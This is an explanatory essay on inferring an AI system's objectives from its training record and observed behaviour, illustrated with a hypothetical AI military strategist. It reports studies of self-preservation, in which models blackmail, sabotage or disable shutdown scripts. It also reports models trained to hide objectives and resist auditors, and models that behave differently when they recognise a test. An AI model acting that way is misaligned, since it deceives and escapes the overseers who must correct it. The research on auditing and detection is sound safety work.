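Mallen also acknowledged that the model omits an AI system's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had raised this point when the model first appeared. A strategist might start with several aims, notice that they conflict, and settle on a principle that training had not selected for.

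If a system keeps learning after deployment, one way to predict its motives at a given time is to consider everything that has influenced them by then. For a strategist that learns from its wars, the twelve campaigns are therefore further training as well as a record of its behavior. If the state rewards only victories, the campaigns may have made the strategist seek victory more than it did at the start.

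Some readers doubted that the three families are the right ones to study. One argued that a system from any of them could behave well or badly in deployment, so the classification doesn't help much in judging its safety. Mallen partly agreed, but thought schemers were much more dangerous than fitness-seekers. The same reader pointed out that developers now shape motives largely through text, for instance by training a system on documents about its own character, and that this fits awkwardly into a framework built around reward. Mallen replied that the causal graph can represent any kind of selection.

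We can use a graph to see which motives score well, but not to determine which of the equally successful ones a system will learn. We would need to know more about the system's training than what the training rewarded.

### What else a training history contains

Some motives may be easier to learn than others, and simplicity is only one of the reasons. A schemer has to work out that a high score serves some other goal. This extra step never changes its behavior during training, so the step might fade and leave a system that simply wants a high score. But a great many long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, because the goals, like the 59,049 policies compatible with the record, needn't be equally likely.

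The order of training may matter too. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* considers a model that at some point works out how to fake good behavior during training to protect its existing values. It would then keep values it could learn before that point. These would probably come up often in early training and be simple to act on, and perhaps also be common in the text it first learned from.

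In our simulator, "destroy the enemy's forces" comes up in the first exercise and requires little understanding of the world, while "achieve the state's political aims at the lowest cost" requires much more. The strategist may therefore learn the simpler objective first. This is speculative, but it gives officials a reason to ask what the strategist was learning in its first weeks, as well as how it scored in its last.

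The documents a model is trained on can also determine what it learns from examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a small language model to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things or because they like American things.

Before the cheese training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to a commitment to affordability, while the other had read documents that attributed them to an attachment to America. Both then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. An observer could have predicted this difference from the documents and the cheese conversations together,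 but not from the conversations alone.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that the company may replace it and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents that explained how the model should think about self-preservation, followed by examples of good behavior in ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, training on examples that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents mattered less when there were many more examples, and in the second model, enough examples with written reasoning did about as well on their own.

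For a strategist, the equivalent would be its military manuals. One manual might explain bold offensives as a way to end wars quickly, and another might praise them as glorious. Two strategists given different manuals could learn from the same simulated campaigns and still give opposite advice about a ceasefire.

### Two ways to pass the same test

Anthropic had complete records of how it trained its Claude 4 models, but at first it did not know why they sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where someone planned to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap.

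They concluded that the blackmail came largely from a gap in the safety training, which a search for a reward that encouraged blackmail would not have found. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, and none of it showed a model using tools to act on its own. When Claude had to act in such a setting, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Two findings support this explanation. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and further reinforcement learning reduced the bad behavior, which would be surprising if reward had caused it.

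Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the results across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of declining very similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
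| Similar examples, with responses that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of this improved kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows show the same result on the test, but training on near-copies of the test did not improve the models' results on separate, broader audits. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score on one such audit, although its training looked much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on near-copies.

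When a strategist accepts a ceasefire in an exercise, officials should therefore check whether its training included similar exercises. If it did, strategists with quite different objectives might all have learned to accept, so the result should barely change the odds officials assign to each objective. If it didn't, accepting is much better evidence of the strategist's objective.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. Although none of the examples resembled the test, the training lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But the models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A strategist might likewise learn from its manuals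 what the state wants without adopting that goal.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction. The model's behavior improved even on tasks and under graders that the training had not used. This held even when the training covered only one domain.

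A developer may still have to investigate why a model did something unexpected. Anthropic's interpretability team now puts significant effort into tracing the causes of misaligned behavior (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a record of its training doesn't contain.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

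In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Three teams, all with the model's weights and training data, discovered the objective. The fourth team failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this team could only send the model messages and read its replies.

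With so few teams, luck or skill may have affected the result. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on a public model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or to answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left out every example that involved any of five of them.

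If the model had learned only separate habits, it should have shown the biases it practiced and not the five it hadn't. It exploited those five as well, as we would expect if it had learned to please reward models in general. Someone without the training data could not have drawn this conclusion, because they wouldn't have known which biases the model had practiced. The result isn't conclusive, since the model had read about all the biases and may have learned simply to act as the documents described. When the researchers trained another version only to imitate high-scoring answers, without comparing them to low-scoring ones, it generalized less well. The choice of training method may therefore affect whether a model learns a broad aim or a set of habits.

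Asking the finished model about its objective helped little. Further training had taught it to resist such questions, and it almost never admitted its objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent replaced the human teams and solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

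A larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), found that the training method affects how easily auditors can discover what a model has learned. It built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret loyalties. An AI investigator that could only talk to the models identified about 37% of the behaviors, and the best additional tools raised this above 50%. Models that had learned a behavior from documents were much easier to investigate than those that had learned it from example conversations. Before being trained to conceal the behavior, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of questions, compared with about 9% for the conversation-trained models. A clean audit should therefore reassure officials less if a strategist learned mainly from examples.

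In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found that human judgment still helped. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, given two hours to review the agent's reports, classified all five models correctly. The agent's own overall assessment identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them.

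The saboteurs did most of their damage in Anthropic's own work, so they would have been hard to tell from the harmless models in tests on unrelated tasks. An audit of a strategist that covered only battles would have the same weakness. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, whereas a strategist that sought authority would have reason to hide.

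## Which further observations narrow the candidates

A state that bought its AI strategist from a foreign company may not have the training data or weights that auditors would want, but it can still watch what the strategist does. How much it learns this way depends more on which situations the strategist faces than on how long the state watches.

### What watching alone recovers

Measuring how much behavior reveals about an agent's aims requires agents whose aims are already known. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025, revised 2026) created such agents by having a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play assigned characters in a text-based dungeon game. The 36 characters paired each of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration and speed) with each of nine value systems from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, which classifies characters as good, neutral or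 evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic.

Treasure tested the agent's motivation. An agent that wants wealth has reason to take a heavy golden idol, while one that wants to move fast has reason to leave it. Encounters tested the agent's value system. In one, an officer offered the agent power in return for help with a corrupt scheme. Starace and Soule kept about 10,000 games in which the agent stayed reasonably close to its character. They trained classifiers on most of these games and tested them on the rest.

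The classifiers identified the motivation in 98 to 100% of the test games, compared with 25% for guessing. The best classifier identified the value system in only 34%, compared with 11% for guessing. Its answers provided 0.52 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify a value system, which is about as useful as narrowing nine equally likely possibilities to six.

An agent's motivation shows in almost everything it does. For example, an agent that wants wealth collects treasure throughout the game. Different value systems lead to the same actions much more often than different motivations do. An agent may help a stranger out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Fewer value systems lead to betraying the stranger, and the classifier did better on evil characters (43% on average) than on good ones (about 31%). In a war, a strategist's preference for speed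 might become clear within a few campaigns. Its reason for helping the state would be much harder to identify, because all four of our strategists help in the same way.

When Starace and Soule raised the share of squares with encounters that tested values from 30% to 81%, and also recorded the questions the agents asked, one type of classifier's accuracy rose only from 19% to 23%. The design of the encounters may be partly responsible. In some of them, the scoring gave neighboring value systems identical ratings for every option, so those encounters could not distinguish between those systems.

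The 34% also depends on how well Llama played its assigned characters. In one game, a warden offered a "chaotic evil" agent power over helpless prisoners. The agent reported the abuse to higher authorities, and this scored 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. Llama's safety training probably explains the choice, but an observer can hardly infer evil values that the agent doesn't act on.

The classifiers were also much less accurate on other models. Without retraining, they identified the motivation in about 60% of games played by three other language models, and the value system in 11 to 22%. They labeled 99% of the games played by a larger Llama model as lawful good. A state would be even worse off, because it has no comparable set of strategists with known objectives to learn from, while these classifiers learned from thousands of games with known characters.

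### Choosing the next environment

An agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square X. It may care only about X, or it may also like square Y, which is on the way. We can test this by moving the walls so that X is eleven steps away and Y is four steps away in another direction. If the agent then goes to Y, we learn that it likes Y too, and roughly how much.

Amin and Singh prove how much this method can reveal when the experimenter can build any environment. They begin by finding the situation the agent likes best. Each environment pairs up the remaining situations, and the agent can stay in one forever or move to the other. Its choices eliminate half of them each time. The same procedure finds the situation it likes least.

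We can then place every other situation on a scale between the best and the worst. Suppose victory is best, defeat is worst, and we want to place a settlement. The strategist can keep the settlement or take a gamble between victory and defeat. If it turns down a 50% chance of victory, the settlement lies in the upper half of the scale, so the next gamble offers 75%. Seven such choices place the settlement to within 1% of the scale's length. One environment can test all the situations at once, so a thousand situations would take about 27 environments: ten to find the best, ten to find the worst and seven to place the rest. In general, the number of environments grows with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of situations and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

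The proof assumes that the agent always chooses what is best for it, that its reward function depends only on the situation and never changes, and that the observer sees its choice in every situation. Amin and Singh call complete control of the environment unrealistic, and in a real war it is impossible, because nobody can offer a strategist a guaranteed settlement or a lottery over the outcome. An observer can offer both in a simulation, but this helps only if the strategist treats simulated outcomes as it would treat real ones.

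They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the others gave nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error on any square was 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it was 0.97 at best.

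In a repeated game, a leader can choose policies for what the follower's response will reveal. A state could choose its exercises the same way. After a thousand river crossings without boats, it would learn more from one crossing with boats than from repeating the same exercise another thousand times.

### When two environments are enough

An observer can learn from a noisy agent's choices how much better one action is than another, and so may need far fewer environments. The two strategists described earlier both advance from the bridgehead nine times in ten. One gets −0.1 for advancing and −2.3 for holding. The other gets 4.9 for advancing and −1.8 for holding, and the bridgehead is worth 5 to it.

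If their discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the first strategist still advances 90% of the time, because it expects nothing from the future whatever it does. The second strategist's main reason to hold was that it would still have the bridgehead next turn. That prospect has lost nearly half its value, so the second strategist now advances 98.6% of the time. A few dozen decisions would be enough to tell the two apart.

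Cao and colleagues found that a second discount factor or set of dynamics removes the ambiguity only if it differs enough from the first. If the two are nearly alike, small errors in the observed frequencies cause large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, at a discount factor of 0.89, the second strategist would advance 90.5% of the time, and distinguishing that from 90% would require observing tens of thousands of decisions.

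A government can't directly change how patient its strategist is. But a chance that an outside power will stop the war on any turn has much the same effect as a lower discount factor, as long as the strategist believes in that chance and doesn't care how things stand when the war stops. The deadlines in Payne's simulated crises changed something similar.

How different is different enough? Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that an observer can run before watching anyone. Let there be $n$ situations and $k$ actions, and let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one situation to another in the two environments. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

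$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. The unknowns are the values of the $n$ situations in each of the two environments, $2n$ in all, and the equations require both sets of values to imply the same reward for every action in every situation. The constant always remains unknown, so the rank must be $2n - 1$. With ten situations and three actions, there are 30 equations for 20 unknowns, and 19 of the equations must be independent.

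Because the test uses only the dynamics and discount factors, a state could apply it to two planned exercises and redesign them if they fail the test. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter version with a margin for error.

The theorem assumes that both agents have the same reward function and choose noisily but optimally. The observer must also know the dynamics and how often each agent takes each action in each situation. Two real wars can't meet these conditions, since most situations arise once or not at all. Two simulators come much closer, and an AI strategist is easier to study in them than a human general because engineers can run identical copies of it thousands of times. If the AI learns between runs, however, its reward function may change, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

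Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent in any number of environments never identifies its reward function if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes by itself whatever the agent does. A strategist might gain 5 or lose 5 from every day of storms, but it would act the same way in both cases because it can't affect the weather. This ambiguity is harmless until the strategist can influence that part of the environment. For example, a strategist that only moves troops might have no influence over an enemy's election until it can also run a propaganda campaign.

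Predicting what an agent will do requires less information than identifying its reward function. In one simulation, wind pushed agents around a grid. Observing four agents in different winds did not identify the reward function, but researchers could use any reward function that fit all four agents' behavior to find the best policy for a new wind pattern.

Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 situations, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward. Assuming that only sales, capital and investment mattered made the reward fully identifiable. An official might similarly assume that an AI strategist cares only about ground, lives and time. If its true objective is authority, the official may still get three precise weights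 for the wrong objective.

### The layout of a battlefield

Suppose that in a desert war, every plan that kills a hundred more soldiers also kills ten more civilians. One strategist loses 1 point for each dead soldier and none for civilians. Another loses 0.5 points for each soldier and 5 for each civilian. Both lose 100 points for each additional hundred soldiers and ten civilians killed, so they rank all the desert plans in the same order. In a city, a plan might save a hundred soldiers but kill fifty more civilians. The first strategist would gain 100 points from this plan and choose it, while the second would lose 200 and reject it.

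*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) proves that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. This happens whenever a second environment allows trade-offs that the first does not, as the city does here. The two environments may differ only in layout. In the paper's example, two small grids contain the same two kinds of square, but one arrangement leaves strictly more reward functions possible than the other.

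They also compare kinds of feedback. A full ranking of every possible course of events, including the bad ones, would rule out more reward functions than seeing only the best courses. With just five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out more than comparisons, because one demonstration of the best choice implies that it beats many alternatives, while one comparison covers only two. This suggests asking an AI strategist to rank some disastrous campaigns as well as watching it win, although the ranking is useful only if it is honest.

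Larian and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that chooses which environments to use and what feedback to give in each. In grid worlds, a learner taught this way made no serious mistakes in layouts it had never seen, while a learner given the same amount of feedback spread at random still had substantial losses. The algorithm needed demonstrations from only four or five environments on average. But the teacher in these experiments already knew the true reward function. A state would not, so it could not choose its exercises as well.

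### Mistakes and near-ties

A strategist that attacks twelve times out of twelve reveals that it prefers attacking, but gives no upper limit on how strongly. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which attacking is worth more to it than waiting. In the noisy model with the noise parameter at 1, it attacks with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If $\Delta$ were below about 1.3, the chance of twelve attacks in a row would be less than 5%. Any larger value is consistent with the record. If the strategist had attacked nine times and waited three times, we could estimate $\Delta$ at about 1.1 and rule out very large values.

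After $n$ decisions, the typical error in an estimate of $\Delta$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Reducing this error to 0.2 would take about 100 decisions from a strategist that chooses each action half the time, and about 280 from one that attacks nine times in ten. If it waits only once in a thousand decisions, we would need about 25,000, so we learn little about how much a player values things by watching it play flawlessly.

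Near-ties are also useful when an agent makes no mistakes. Amin and Singh use a series of gambles to approach the point where the agent would be indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome. That point reveals the value of the sure outcome.

We can infer different things from a mistake depending on its cause. The formula assumes that a strategist makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones. But if the strategist waited because it had misread a map, the delay is evidence about its beliefs and shouldn't be counted as evidence of a weak preference.

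*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. Its "failures" are pairs of texts that the current estimate of the reward function ranks in the wrong order or scores nearly equally.

They trained several small models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they tried to recover this reward from 20,000 pairs of texts per model, each containing one text from before the training and one from after. Ordinary IRL methods treat all the pairs alike, while their failure-aware method gives the difficult pairs extra weight and requires a clearer preference in each.

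After retraining with the failure-aware reward, about 6% of a model's outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for the ordinary inferred reward and 4% for the true reward. In a test on 10,000 online comments, the failure-aware reward was right on 1,001 that the ordinary one got wrong, while the reverse was true for 457.

It's much less clear that the method came closer to the true reward function. Patel and colleagues write that it did, but their measurements show this only when true toxicity labels helped identify the failures. When the method identified the failures without those labels, its distance from the true reward rose from about 0.7 to more than 0.8, even though it classified texts better.

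Requiring the model to show a clear preference between two texts may rule out its true reward function. Patel and colleagues prove that this requirement shrinks the set of reward functions that fit, but any extra requirement would do that. If the model was almost indifferent between the texts, the true reward function is among those excluded. A near-tie is informative because it is close, so anyone studying a strategic agent should record it as a near-tie.

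### Changing one condition

After a surprising incident, investigators can replay it with one thing changed.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported an experiment in which language models worked through a series of problems and were warned partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or just to finish the task. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting when researchers added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The researchers also removed the conflict by asking the models to shut themselves down in the middle of the task, and the models always complied.

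A state could replay a military exercise in the same way. Suppose that during an exercise, an AI strategist attacks the computers of a real company that has nothing to do with the war. It may have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, or it may have known the company was real and not cared. The state can rerun the exercise and tell the strategist that the company is real and uninvolved. If the strategist attacks just as often as before, a misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation, provided the strategist believed what it was told.

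### When the strategist can recognize a test

If the strategist spares the company in the replay, it may have better aims than the first attack suggested, or it may have noticed that the replay was a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no amount of the same kind of testing can distinguish between two such explanations.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the agent's behavior in only a finite set of possible interactions, and that the agent's choices may depend on signs that it is being evaluated, such as the style of a prompt. It also assumes that two candidate objectives lead to the same behavior in every interaction the evaluator sees but to different behavior in some other interaction. Both objectives then produce every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no rule that chooses between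 them using those results can do better than guessing.

The conclusion would follow from the final assumption even if the agent never noticed a test. An agent that responds to signs of testing makes the problem harder to fix by adding tests. For example, a state whose record lacks a ceasefire offer can stage one, but if the strategist can tell the staged offer from a real one, the record still doesn't cover a real offer.

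Tests still expose failures and eliminate every objective that would have led to different behavior in them, but under Santos-Grueiro's assumptions they can't reduce the remaining objectives to one. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that finding out an agent's objective is always impossible. The theorem also covers models that behave differently in tests because they are fragile, so it doesn't imply that any model is deceptive. It is also consistent with the results on choosing environments, which assume that the agent doesn't adapt its behavior to the evaluation.

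Another result in the paper limits how much behavior can change between tests and real use. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the one reveals about the other (here in natural units). If tests and real situations are equally common, the probability of any given action can differ between them by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

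Suppose a strategist has a single clue about whether an offer is staged or real, and the clue is right 55% of the time. Its acceptance rates for staged and real offers can then differ by at most about 10 percentage points, so if it accepts 95% of staged offers, it must accept at least about 85% of real ones. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points, which doesn't rule out a strategist that accepts most staged offers and refuses most real ones.

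A state may therefore learn more by making its exercises harder to recognize than by holding more of them. A simulated ceasefire offer would be difficult to disguise, because a real one comes with news reports, diplomatic messages and troop movements, and a strategist with access to all of these could check one against another.

### Decisions that allow for what remains

The state will have to decide how to use its strategist while several candidate objectives still fit. Most methods for learning rewards pick one reward function that fits and proceed as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest loss in the worst case:

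$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} L(R,x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that still fit, and $L(R,x)$ is the loss from choosing option $x$ if $R$ is the true one.

In the paper's example, an observer wants to know how strongly Alice prefers one path along a three-lane road to another, which depends on how much she likes the objects in each lane. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the answer could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. Someone who picked one of the remaining reward functions arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Alice's true preference in the simulation was 0.39.

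The same rule can help a state decide what role to give its strategist when the enemy offers terms. In the small war, a victory-seeking strategist with full control would refuse the ceasefire, causing the state a loss of 110. The other losses in this table are invented.

| Role in the ceasefire decision | Loss if it serves the state | Loss if it seeks victories | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0 | 110 | 110 |
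| Advises ministers, who decide | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Has no part | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The robust choice is to let the strategist advise. If the state can't tolerate a loss above 10, none of these roles is safe enough. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence in such cases, or accepting a weaker guarantee if none is available. They use the remaining worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a particular decision. By this measure, the record of twelve campaigns is sufficient for planning another attack in *campaign*, where both strategists would choose the same action, but far from sufficient for letting the strategist decide about peace.

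The worst case depends heavily on which candidates the state leaves open. If it rules out nothing, even the best policy risks at least half the worst possible loss. A single far-fetched candidate can also determine the choice, because the rule ignores how likely each candidate is. Lazzati and Metelli accept this because they assume the observer has no probabilities to use.

A state that does have probabilities can compare average losses instead. With the figures in the table, the average loss is lower if the strategist advises than if it decides alone, unless the chance that it seeks victories is below 5%. At odds of 12 to 1 that it serves the state, that chance is nearly 8%, so having it advise is still better on average.
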